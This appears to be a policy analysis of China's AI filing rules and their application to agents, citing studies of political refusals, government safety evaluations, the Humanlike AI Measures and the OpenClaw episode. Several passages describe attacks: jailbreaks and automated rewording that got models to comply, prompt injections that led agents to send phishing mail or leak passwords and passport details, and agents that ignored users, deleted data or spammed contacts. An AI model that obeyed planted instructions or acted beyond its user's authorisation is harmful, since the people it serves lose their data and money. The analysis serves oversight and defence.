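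These tests make it unlikely that training data or weak technology fully explains the refusals. But they can't separate the effect of filing from that of other Chinese laws or a developer's own nervousness about politics, because any of these would lead a model to refuse sensitive questions and answer harmless ones.

ChatGLM provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of the rules' effect. Pan and Xu used a version released before the 2023 measures took effect on 15 August, and it refused far less often than the three Chinese models released later. The think tank CEIAS summarises the study as finding refusal rates of 30 to 60 per cent for Chinese models, but that range leaves out ChatGLM.

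But this is one model from one developer. If the release date made no difference, the only early model among the four would still have a one-in-four chance of having the lowest refusal rate. ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which may have made its developers less cautious. It was already regulated, since the deep synthesis rules had covered chatbots since January 2023. Pan and Xu call the pattern suggestive and say that their study does not establish causation. Both disclosed that they own shares in American technology companies and said this had not influenced the work.

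### The same petition in two countries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on newer models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activities and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined when the city was Chinese and pointed the user to official channels.

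The four Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. Each received 72 requests in English for each type of place, as did four American models.

| Setting of the request | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| A fictional place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The requests differed only in whether they named China, so naming China must have caused the extra refusals. The experiment did not vary whether a model had been filed, so it provides no causal evidence about the effect of filing.

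The American models also refused more often when the request was about China, by about 23 percentage points, compared with 62 for the Chinese models. China's filing tests probably had little effect on Claude or GPT, so some of the extra refusals probably come from training data or general caution. The remaining 39-point gap could come from any difference between the two groups, including filing.

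Refusals also depended on the type of activity. The Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6 per cent of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even among requests that supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6 to 53.7 per cent when the user wanted to mobilise others.

This closely fits the filing system's concern with "social mobilization capabilities", but it also fits older Chinese censorship. Liu and colleagues took the idea from research published in 2013, nine years before the first algorithm filing. That research found that censors often left criticism of the government on social media but removed posts that could help people act together.

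The 62-point gap in English was about 42 points smaller in Chinese. This counts slightly against filing as the main cause, because officials presumably test these models mostly in Chinese, so filing might be expected to make them most sensitive to China in that language. The gap shrank partly because the models deflected 23 per cent of political requests in Chinese, for example by referring the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting these deflections as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but it remains smaller than in English.

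Broad comparisons between countries are also fragile. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests, but this difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models.

### Trained into the model or added to the service?

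A refusal can come from the model itself or from the moderation layer around it, and the user may see the same apology either way. If it comes from the model, the behavior is in the weights and remains when someone runs them elsewhere.

Some blocking clearly comes from filters outside the model. When Pan and Xu tried the services by hand, certain questions made Ernie Bot suggest a change of topic and then erase the conversation from the user's history. A model can't delete a chat history by itself, so the surrounding software must have done it. Pan and Xu found restrictions on single responses, whole conversations and user accounts. Their main study used programming interfaces and measured only the responses, so it may understate the restrictions people encounter in the apps.

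Filters also affect audits of foreign models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found a higher refusal rate in the chat interface of Google's Gemini and attributed it to safety filters. It also found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. The study warns that some refusals may only mean that a model doesn't know the person.

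Other political behaviour is in the weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them without the company's filters. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 still agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 12 per cent of its answers in Chinese and 5 per cent in English. In a later CAISI test with more questions, Kimi K2 Thinking, another open-weight model, agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. CAISI changed the questions between the two tests, so the figures do not show that Kimi is more partisan than DeepSeek.

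Training data could explain some of this without any deliberate act by the developers. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in *Nature* of how Chinese propaganda enters training data and may affect models built outside China. The researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also found signs of censorship in every model it tested.

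The filing tests give companies a reason to train refusals into the model, because the national standard's pass mark applies to the model without its filters, and one of the officials' test accounts also runs without them.

Researchers could measure how much refusal comes from the model and how much from the service by putting the same questions to DeepSeek's Chinese app and to the downloaded weights of the same version. They would also need to match the system prompt and settings, which can change an answer. If the app refused 60 per cent of the questions and the weights 25 per cent, the service would be adding 35 points. Liu and colleagues can't separate the two with their data because they counted both blocks by a company's platform and refusals written by the model as refusals.

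### Does filing cause the refusals?

The most direct evidence comes from lawyers who have taken companies through the filing process. They told Bit Wise that companies retrained their models after officials disliked the answers. If their accounts are right, filing changes at least some models before the public sees them. The lawyers did not measure the change, though, and a company might have made the same corrections later under pressure from users or an enforcement campaign.

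Officials have also reported changes after launch. In its account of a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the CAC said that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that companies including 360 had got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The CAC has an interest in making its campaigns look successful, and it published no test results from before and after. Still, its account names companies and describes specific changes, so it is better evidence of government influence than a difference in refusal rates. But the campaign could have reached the same companies without a filing system.

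Filing therefore probably makes some models more restrictive about Chinese politics, but how much more is unknown. The differences between Chinese and foreign models are consistent with such an effect but do not prove it, and they should not all be attributed to filing.

### Requests for help with attacks and weapons

The filing tests put less weight on cyberattacks and biological weapons, and most of the independent evidence on these risks comes from governments and safety organisations with interests of their own. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the Trump administration has told it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI therefore has some reason to look for faults in Chinese products, though this doesn't make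 its measurements wrong.

In July 2026 CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which covers an open-weight model from a Beijing company. The same month it worked with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), another government body, on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also tested GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

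| Model | Evaluator | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI | Openly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | Answered 94%, compared with 8% for US models |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks | Refused most, with or without a jailbreak |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 long tasks that involve turning software flaws into working attacks | Refused none |
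| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more often than US models and less often than other Chinese ones |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | Offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks open to misuse | Refused none |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Developing attacks and breaking into a simulated company network | Safeguards did not stop it from trying; it completed the break-in once in 10 attempts |

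In the tests, GLM-5.2 usually refused when someone openly asked for help with a crime, but it went ahead when the same kind of work came as a long technical task with no stated criminal purpose. Security researchers do such tasks legitimately, so refusing isn't always the right response, but a criminal can also leave out the purpose.

In the GLM-5.2 safety tests, CAISI left on the extra filters that American companies use in their public services. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights, without added filters. That comparison is fair for someone choosing a model to run on their own servers, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's hosted service. CAISI warns that tests of the hosted versions might give different results, especially on safety.

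Chinese evaluators have also found weaknesses, so the problem is harder to attribute to American bias. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that a large state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. *ChinAI #351* describes how companies register for CAICT's voluntary tests to earn a certificate. These tests may overstate how well the industry performs, because a company that expected to do badly would have little reason to take part.

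Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, runs a monitoring platform for frontier models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia probably needs good relations with Chinese developers and officials, but these findings are not especially flattering. They don't isolate the effect of filing, since the platform also covers models from outside China.

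GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than the DeepSeek models had a year earlier. This is weak evidence that the filing system helped, even though the national safety standard took effect between the two releases. Different companies made the models, CAISI used different tests, and the standard has no pass mark for resisting jailbreaks.

Even on politics, a model that often refuses requests may comply when they are reworded. Liu and colleagues used an automated system to keep rewording political requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, and the models eventually complied in 74.5 per cent of cases. The result is preliminary, but it is consistent with a test regime that mostly counts answers to questions asked once.

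### Agents that obey the wrong person

An injection attack can make an agent follow a stranger's planted instructions instead of its user's, which CAISI calls agent hijacking.

In the 2025 tests, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords. CAISI's summary doesn't give the underlying rates, so the ratio could reflect, for example, 12 per cent against 1 per cent or 96 per cent against 8 per cent.

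Newer Chinese models may be harder to hijack. CAISI built a simulated office with emails, calendars and documents to test GLM-5.2, and none of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried succeeded. Attacks tailored to the model by an automated system did eventually work. GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

There is less evidence on DeepSeek's current models. In May, CAISI (2026) published a full evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that measured its ability and cost, but not its safeguards. The 12-fold figure therefore describes older models and shouldn't be applied to everything DeepSeek now offers.

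A service can pass every content test in its filing and still obey malicious instructions planted in the text it reads. The Guangzhou company's booking agent might open a hotel's email that contains a planted instruction to forward the traveller's passport details. The agent might then send them to the attacker and tell the user, "Your room is confirmed." That message contains nothing subversive, discriminatory or obscene, so a banned-word filter would let it through, and so would an official who read only the conversation.

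The same agent might refuse if a user asked it how to steal a passport. But refusing a bad question is a different ability from recognising a bad instruction in the middle of a legitimate task, and the national standard sets a pass mark only for refusing bad questions.

These tests show that leading Chinese developers have released models with these weaknesses while the filing system was in force. DeepSeek's service had completed its filing by March 2025, and the company released R1-0528 about two months later. The results don't prove that filing has no effect on how models handle harmful requests or hijacking, because the evaluators did not test comparable unfiled models, which might have done worse. The registries also don't show which version of a model a company filed.

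### Copies that run elsewhere

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, all release open-weight models. The filing rules cover only public services in mainland China, so they do not apply to a company in Brazil that runs the weights for Brazilian customers, or to a hobbyist in Shanghai who runs them at home. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the same weights must itself file or register.

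A copy of a model's weights comes without the original service's filters, user accounts and monitoring, but it keeps whatever the developer trained into it, at least at first. It can therefore carry Chinese political restrictions abroad. Pan and Xu mention GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists that uses Alibaba's Qwen model and has made users concerned about censorship.

The safeguards in the weights also pass to the new owner, who can remove them. CAISI left the safeguards in place when it tested GLM-5.2 and regards its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, developers permanently lose control of a model once they release its weights, because others can share copies and run them unmonitored.

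Chinese authorities could still influence a model before its release. Tech Policy Press infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. Some developers may be growing more careful. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Kimi was curbing offensive cyber use.

Once a model's weights are public, a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it. If officials found that the Guangzhou company's agent was leaking passport details, they could order the company to fix its service or shut it down that day. Someone in another country who had downloaded the model a month earlier could keep using the flawed version and might never hear about the order.

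## Which agents must file today, and which fall outside?

A company that offers an agent to the public in mainland China generally has to file or register it if the agent produces text, images or other content. An agent that a company runs only for its own staff, or that someone runs at home, generally falls outside this requirement. No binding rule makes the duty depend on whether a system can take actions, and the Agent Opinions, the policy document of May 2026, are not binding.

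The table applies those rules to six agents. The last, OpenClaw, is a free, open-source agent program that became a craze in China in early 2026. The answers are interpretations, and a provincial CAC office could disagree with any of them.

| Agent | Likely route | Who files | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone assistant that operates other apps | Algorithm filing and generative AI filing | The phone maker or the supplier of the assistant | Whether the filing covers what the assistant does inside other companies' apps |
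| Shopping agent that pays | Algorithm filing, plus generative AI filing or local registration | The company offering the agent | Whether the power to pay makes any difference |
| Workplace agent sold to companies | Probably the same as for a public chatbot | The seller | Whether business customers are "the public" |
| Coding agent | The same as for a public chatbot | The company offering it, if it has a presence in China | Whether writing code can trigger a rule about public opinion |
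| Agent that calls a filed model | Local registration, and perhaps algorithm filing | The company that built the agent | Who counts as the provider when users build agents on a platform |
| OpenClaw on a user's own machine | None | Nobody | Cloud services that install and run it for the user |

### Phone assistants and shopping agents

Phone assistants are the clearest case because several have already filed. In July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced seven on-phone services: one each from Apple, Huawei, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and Samsung, and a version of ByteDance's Doubao model for Nubia phones. A model is therefore not exempt just because it runs on the phone instead of on a company's servers.

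The scope of such a filing is less clear once the assistant operates other apps. Suppose a user asks for dinner, and the assistant opens a delivery app, picks a restaurant and places the order. The delivery company has filed the algorithm that ranks the restaurants, and the phone maker has filed the assistant. But the assistant may choose the third restaurant on the list for reasons that appear in neither filing. An official could treat that choice as part of the generative service, or as the output of a separate ranking or decision-making algorithm that needs its own filing.

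The assistant may also see more than it needs. The law firm Reed Smith warns that agents working from screenshots can capture everything on the screen, including material that never appears in their output. While ordering dinner, the assistant might capture a message from the user's doctor. China's personal information law applies to such capture whether or not the assistant's provider has filed.

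A company offering a shopping agent that makes payments would probably have to file the algorithm the agent uses to rank and recommend products. It would also need a generative AI filing, or local registration if the agent directly calls a filed model. The shops the agent buys from and the bank that moves the money would not have to file for the agent. The three founding rules require no further filing for payments, although financial and consumer rules still apply.

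A simpler shopping agent might not have to be filed. One example would be a service that detects when a household is low on milk, chooses and pays for a carton, and sends only a receipt. It generates almost no content, gives nobody a channel for opinions and is unlikely to mobilise anyone. On an ordinary reading of the public-opinion trigger, the company would not have to file this agent, even though it can make payments, while a company offering a chatbot that only recommends milk would have to file. A cautious lawyer would probably still advise the agent's company to ask its provincial office.

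### Workplace agents

Reed Smith thinks that if a company turns an agent built for its own staff into a product for customers or suppliers, regulators will probably treat this as providing it to the public and expect both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing. In practice, only Chinese companies and foreign companies with a local presence can apply.

This is one firm's advice, and it relies on a broad meaning of "public". A software company whose three clients are all banks might reasonably say it has no public users, but its product could reach thousands of employees. Bit Wise's informants also thought the duty might cover business products. The company has good reason to file if it can, since a client's lawyers may ask for the filing number anyway.

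Internal agents are harder to classify when they deal with outsiders. A bank's staff might operate an agent that reads and answers customers' emails, so that customers receive the generated text. If customers can write back and get another automatic answer, the agent starts to look like a public chatbot. The 2023 measures do not specify how much contact with outsiders turns internal use into a public service.

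The exemption for internal use covers some of the agents with the most access. Reed Smith counts nearly 100 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in major agent products in the first quarter of 2026. Some let an attacker take over an agent on a company's machine by luring a user to a malicious web page. Because these agents often have wide access to internal systems and little isolation, an attacker who controls one can quickly reach much of the company.

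Other laws still apply to internal agents. Companies must protect their networks and personal data, and Reed Smith advises them to report security incidents within four hours of detection, or sooner for the most serious ones. The authorities may therefore first learn that an internal agent exists when a company reports that it has leaked something, since the agent would not appear in the filing system.

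### Coding agents and agents on borrowed models

A public coding agent generates text in the form of code, so the 2023 measures cover it if a company offers it in mainland China. Its link to public opinion is weak, since a developer who asks it to fix a payroll program isn't addressing the public, though the same agent could quickly build a petition website. Because officials have read the public-opinion trigger for filing broadly, a Chinese company that launched a coding agent without filing or registering would be taking a risk.

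The 2023 measures cover services offered from abroad, but a foreign developer of coding agents can't file without a presence in China. Under AGORA's English text of the measures, the CAC can have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. Programmers also download many coding agents directly, bypassing the phone app stores, which check filings for chatbots.

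A company that builds an agent that directly calls a filed model would normally register the agent locally. The model's developer has already filed and does not need to file again for each customer's agent. Responsibility is more complicated on platforms where users build agents themselves. Suppose a teacher writes instructions for a homework agent on a large chatbot platform and shares it with 3,000 strangers. The platform runs the model, but the teacher decided what the agent does, and the 2023 measures include individuals in their definition of a provider.

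In practice, the authorities seem to hold the platform responsible. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Shanghai's internet regulator announced on 26 June 2026 that more than 14,000 agents had been taken off platforms there. The AI company MiniMax, for example, removed agents that helped people bet on sport. Ten days later, the CAC gave almost the same number for its whole national campaign, which also covered websites and apps. Either nearly all the products in the national total were agents from Shanghai, or the two offices counted differently. In either case, it seems unlikely that thousands of individual creators, such as teachers and hobbyists, would each file with a provincial office.

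### OpenClaw at home and in the cloud

Someone who runs OpenClaw at home with an open-weight model does not have to file, because they aren't offering it to anyone else. OpenClaw's developers publish software rather than run a service for the Chinese public, and the same is true of whoever released the model weights. A user who connects OpenClaw to a foreign model over the internet doesn't have to file either. The foreign provider might be breaking the 2023 measures, depending on whether it offers its service in China.

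The answer changes when a Chinese company runs OpenClaw for other people. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu launched their own versions, replacing the foreign model with state-approved Chinese ones, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster*. These versions look like ordinary public services built on filed models, so filing or registration should apply.

Cloud companies also offered one-click installation, which is harder to classify. If a cloud company rents out a server with OpenClaw preinstalled and the customer chooses the model, the company can argue that it supplies only computing power. If it also supplies the model and a chat window, it looks much more like a provider. Two customers could therefore run the same agent with the same access to their email, but only one would be using a service that someone had to file.

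### Public opinion as a test for agents

The public-opinion trigger applies to services that could influence or organise people. This works fairly well for a news feed, because much of the danger comes from the number of people it reaches.

The user's accounts and permissions matter more with an agent. In a May 2026 commentary, Xinhua gave mistaken trades, equipment faults and leaks of private data as examples of what can go wrong. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao finds that the earlier regulations gave limited guidance on autonomous agents.

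An agent that pays 200 invoices a day for a manufacturer, averaging 20,000 yuan each, would misdirect 40,000 yuan a day if it sent 1 per cent of them to the wrong account. The manufacturer does not file it because it has no public users. A public poetry generator with 200 users would probably have to be filed, even though it has no access to other systems.

There is a case for leaving the invoice agent alone. The manufacturer loses its own money when the agent fails, so it has good reason to check the agent's work, and the CAC has no particular skill in accounting. The case is weaker when someone else bears the loss. If a planted instruction made the agent send out suppliers' bank details, the suppliers would be harmed by a system they had never agreed to use.

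The trigger does have some relevance to agents, because an agent with a messaging account can reach many people quickly. One OpenClaw user's agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage, according to *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint. A few thousand such agents posting about a protest would certainly have "social mobilization capabilities", but they would still fall outside the filing system if their owners ran them at home.

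Officials interpret the filing trigger so broadly that the poor fit doesn't affect whether most public-facing agents file. The poor fit matters more for agents outside public services, and for what officials look for in the agents that do file.

### The Humanlike AI Measures

China's newest binding rules cover some products that companies call agents, but they do so because of the emotional attachment these products create. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other bodies issued the Humanlike AI Measures on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. Article 2 of the final text applies them to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public sustained emotional interaction. An AI girlfriend is the obvious example, but the article also mentions care and support.

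The final text requires the emotional interaction to be sustained, which the Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft did not. It also adds exclusions for customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found that the final version softened several of the draft's requirements but strengthened child protection.

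The Guangzhou company's flight-booking agent would therefore fall outside the Measures, even with a human name and a cheerful voice. If it began asking the user about their divorce every evening, it might fall within them. The Measures do not specify how many conversations or days make an interaction sustained. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university journal, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for unclear definitions and for leaving it uncertain which companies are regulated. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which could help where one company supplies a model and another turns it into a companion.

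A provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to its provincial CAC office in any of these situations:

- It launches a humanlike service or adds such a function.
- New technology causes a major change in the service.
- The service has at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- The service may pose a security risk to matters such as national security or the public interest.
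- The authorities specify another reason.

The final text keeps the draft's user thresholds. They don't exempt small services, because launching a service also requires an assessment. A new companion app with 50 users needs an assessment, and would presumably need another on reaching 100,000 monthly users. The thresholds probably matter most for apps that were already running when the Measures took effect. It is unclear from the text whether an app that stays above a threshold must keep repeating the assessment.

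The assessment must cover some things that an ordinary filing leaves out: users' ages, how long they use the service, how the provider has handled complaints, and whether it has fixed serious problems that it or the authorities found. Provincial offices must review the assessment reports every year and can inspect a company on site. Providers must also complete algorithm filing, and officials must check those materials annually. This should give the CAC more recent information about companion apps than about most other filed services.

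The assessment's list of topics doesn't specifically cover tools or accounts, though. If a companion could also order gifts or transfer money, the provider would have to explain how it responds to a user in crisis, but not necessarily what the companion can spend. The closest provision requires the provider to intervene when it discovers that a user is facing or has suffered a major financial loss. This might help a user who is being defrauded, but the provider may not discover the fraud until the money is gone.

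Other duties are more specific. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a parent's consent before offering other humanlike services to children under 14. They must remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave easily. App stores must check a service's assessment and filing. The maximum fine is normally 100,000 yuan, but it rises to 200,000 yuan (a little under $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the Measures probably don't cover internal services or providers based abroad.

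### Why Doubao and Qwen withdrew their agents

Less than two weeks before the Measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would withdraw custom agents from Doubao and Qwen, two of China's biggest chatbot apps. ByteDance told users on 3 July that Doubao's agent feature would close on 15 July. The next morning, Alibaba said that Qwen would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its wider agent functions on 15 July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao app in June.

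Most of these agents were customised chat characters. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) describes how users could turn the general chatbot into a tutor, a role-playing character or a companion by giving it a name, a personality and a way of speaking. Some agents had particular skills or tasks, but the reports do not describe them as controlling bank accounts or other software. The withdrawals therefore reveal little about how companies would respond to rules on payments or file access.

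Some users complained on the social network Weibo about losing long-term companions. Qwen's users could no longer open their old conversations after the shutdown. Doubao gave its users until 15 October to view and export theirs, according to Ma and Zhang.

The timing is strong evidence that the Measures played a part. Three competitors removed similar features within about six weeks, two of them on the day the rules took effect. A platform that kept its characters would have had to identify children, keep virtual partners away from them and watch for users in distress. A platform with many characters written by strangers could not easily know which ones people had come to depend on.

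But in the notices that Chen quotes, neither company blamed the rules. Doubao referred only to "product function adjustments". Liu Dingding, an internet commentator whom Ma and Zhang interviewed, thought the companies wanted to prevent abuse and meet the rules, but also to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. Chat characters cost money to run, and many users may never have paid for them. ByteDance was still interested in other kinds of agents, since Doubao had launched a paid professional plan with agent features in June.

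The breadth of the withdrawals fits either explanation. The Measures exclude tutors and work assistants that don't form emotional relationships, so the companies could have kept those and removed only the companions. They may have found it cheaper to close everything than to sort thousands of agents, or they may have wanted to drop the feature anyway and found July a convenient time. Internal cost figures might show which explanation is right, but neither company has published any.

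The Measures most likely made a marginal product not worth keeping. The maximum fine would be trivial for ByteDance, so the burden of compliance and the risk of removal from app stores probably mattered more. A binding rule with specific duties and a fixed date can evidently change what large companies offer before anyone is punished. But because the companies removed the product, the episode is not evidence that such rules make agents safer for people who keep using them.

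### The official response to OpenClaw

The authorities could not simply hold OpenClaw back at the filing stage. The agent appeared in November 2025, and people soon used it to clear their inboxes, book restaurants and check in for flights. By March, Tencent, Alibaba and others were offering easy ways to install it, and local governments, including those of Shenzhen and Wuxi, were promising subsidies worth millions of yuan to start-ups that built on it.

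The table lists the main official steps that month. It draws on ThePrint, China Daily (2026), Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*.

| Date in March 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | National computer emergency response team | Warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile" |
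| By 11 March | Authorities overseeing government agencies, state companies and banks | Warned against installing it on office devices; banned it for some staff and required prior approval for others |
| About the same time | Industry ministry's vulnerability database | Published security guidelines |
| About the same time | Central bank | Issued a warning on AI in finance |
| 13 March | A centre under the public security ministry | Warned that many installations were open to the internet |
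| 22 March | Emergency response team and a cybersecurity association | Published guidelines for users, companies, developers and cloud providers |

The workplace restrictions are the least certain entry, because Bloomberg relied on people who spoke anonymously about private notices. The restrictions they described varied in strictness. Some bank and government employees could not install OpenClaw even on personal phones that used the office network, and one source said a ban extended to the families of military personnel. Some organisations told staff to report existing installations so security teams could check and perhaps remove them.

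These warnings dealt with permissions, which are far closer to what can go wrong with an agent than a list of forbidden keywords is. The emergency response team explained that OpenClaw could read local files, call outside services and install extensions, and that a hidden instruction on a web page might cause it to reveal the keys stored on a computer. The public security centre warned that OpenClaw might ignore its user's instructions and delete data. The guidelines of 22 March advised people to run it on a separate device or in an isolated environment, without administrator rights and away from sensitive personal data.

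For most people, though, this was only advice. A bank could enforce a ban on its own computers, but nobody was going to check whether a student had given OpenClaw administrator rights. The authorities had more influence over the cloud companies that installed OpenClaw for customers, and they assessed the safety of those companies' platforms, according to AI Safety in China.

The standards committee TC260 also drafted guidance on "OpenClaw-like agents". According to Reed Smith's summary, the draft recommends that a company keep a register of approved agents, recording how each is deployed, who is responsible for it and what it can access. The register would contain some of the information missing from the visible filing forms, but the regulator would not automatically receive a copy.

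*OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by September the craze had faded and the United States had more OpenClaw installations than China. The warnings may have contributed, particularly in state companies. But people also get bored with new software, and some probably moved to Chinese versions or other agents. No one has compared workplaces that banned OpenClaw with similar ones that didn't.

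The authorities used the same approach in July with Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic. They alleged that it contained "security backdoor vulnerabilities" and told users to uninstall it (Hale, 2026, *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*). The accusations included spying on businesses and tracking users' locations, while Anthropic defended the feature as necessary for security. At the time, committees of the US House of Representatives were investigating American companies that used Chinese models (Constantin, 2026, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*), so the warning may have reflected rivalry between the two countries as well as concern about the software.

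## What do China's 2026 policies on agents add?

The official warnings about OpenClaw dealt with a single program. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a policy for agents in general, the Agent Opinions. Standards, court guidance and industry pacts followed over the next six months. Most of these documents are advice, plans or promises. The clearest exception is a November notice that binds manufacturers of phones and other devices.

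| Instrument | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Opinions | 8 May | Recommended (policy document) |
| Agent interconnection standard, GB/Z 185-2026 | June | Voluntary |
| TC260 security guidelines on agents | 1 July | Recommended |
| Pact on personal information in agents | July | Voluntary |
| Supreme People's Court opinion on AI disputes | 7 September | Guidance for courts on applying binding laws |
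| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September | Recommended |
| Pact on agent development | 4 November | Voluntary |
| Industry ministry notice on devices with agents | 6 November | Binding on device makers |
| AI guidelines for banks and insurers | Not final in mid-2026 | Pending |
| Revised measures on internet information services | Draft in July | Pending; binding if adopted |

### What the Agent Opinions contain

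The Opinions have 38 points. Ten concern security and governance, and most of the rest promote agents, suggesting 19 areas of use, from farming to the courts. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027, and the Opinions are part of that effort. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a full English translation, describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

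In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a translation of the official press briefing, a CAC official names three risks: privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour. The filing tests mostly do not cover these risks.

### Who makes the decision?

Point 6 sorts an agent's decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent does by itself and have the final say over those actions. The agent must stay within its authorisation.

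The Opinions don't assign any actual decision to a class, which leaves that work to later rules, standards or the developers themselves. The Guangzhou company from the earlier examples might divide up its flight-booking agent's work like this:

| Class | Possible decisions |
|---|---|
| User only | Sending passport details to a company the user has never dealt with |
| With authorisation | Paying for a flight within the budget and dates the user has set |
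| Agent alone | Searching, comparing fares, discarding flights that arrive too late |

The Opinions don't settle whether a user's authorisation covers one action, a kind of action or a total, and much depends on this. A user could approve each payment, or tick a box once when installing the app. An agent with permission to spend up to 2,000 yuan per booking could make ten bookings of 1,900 yuan in an afternoon and spend 19,000 yuan without exceeding its limit.

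The user's final say is also hard to apply to actions that nobody can undo. If the agent reports a payment only after the money has gone, the user has little left to decide. A developer who took this right seriously would make the agent ask first or give the user time to cancel.

Point 7 calls for built-in rules and guardrails to control agents' behaviour. It also calls for research into making their actions verifiable and traceable in key uses, perhaps with a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily alter.

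Suppose the booking agent pays twice. A useful record would show the user's request, the pages the agent read, each call to the payment service and whether the user approved it. An investigator could then tell whether the model misunderstood the request, the payment service failed or someone had planted an instruction on a web page. A blockchain would make it harder for the company to change these entries later, but the company could still record something false. The Opinions don't specify what a record should contain, how long a company should keep it or who may read it.

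### Filing, testing and recall

Point 11 comes closest to the existing filing system. It divides agents by where people use them and how much effect they could have. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses to permit and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, information reporting, supervision by platforms and industry self-regulation.

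This would be a change from the public-opinion trigger, because the text of point 11 doesn't limit filing to public services. An agent that suggests drug doses to hospital staff could therefore need a filing even though no patient talks to it. A public joke-writing agent might count as low-risk, but its provider would still have to file or register it as a generative service, since the Opinions don't change the 2023 measures.

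Recall would also be new. Officials can already order a company to correct a service, and app stores can remove it. A recall, as with cars, suggests that the company must also deal with the copies customers already have. This might only mean restoring an older version if the agent runs on the company's own servers, but if customers have installed it on thousands of factory computers, the company would first have to locate those copies. The Opinions don't define "recall", and they are equally brief about "information reporting", which could mean anything from an annual form to an urgent accident report.

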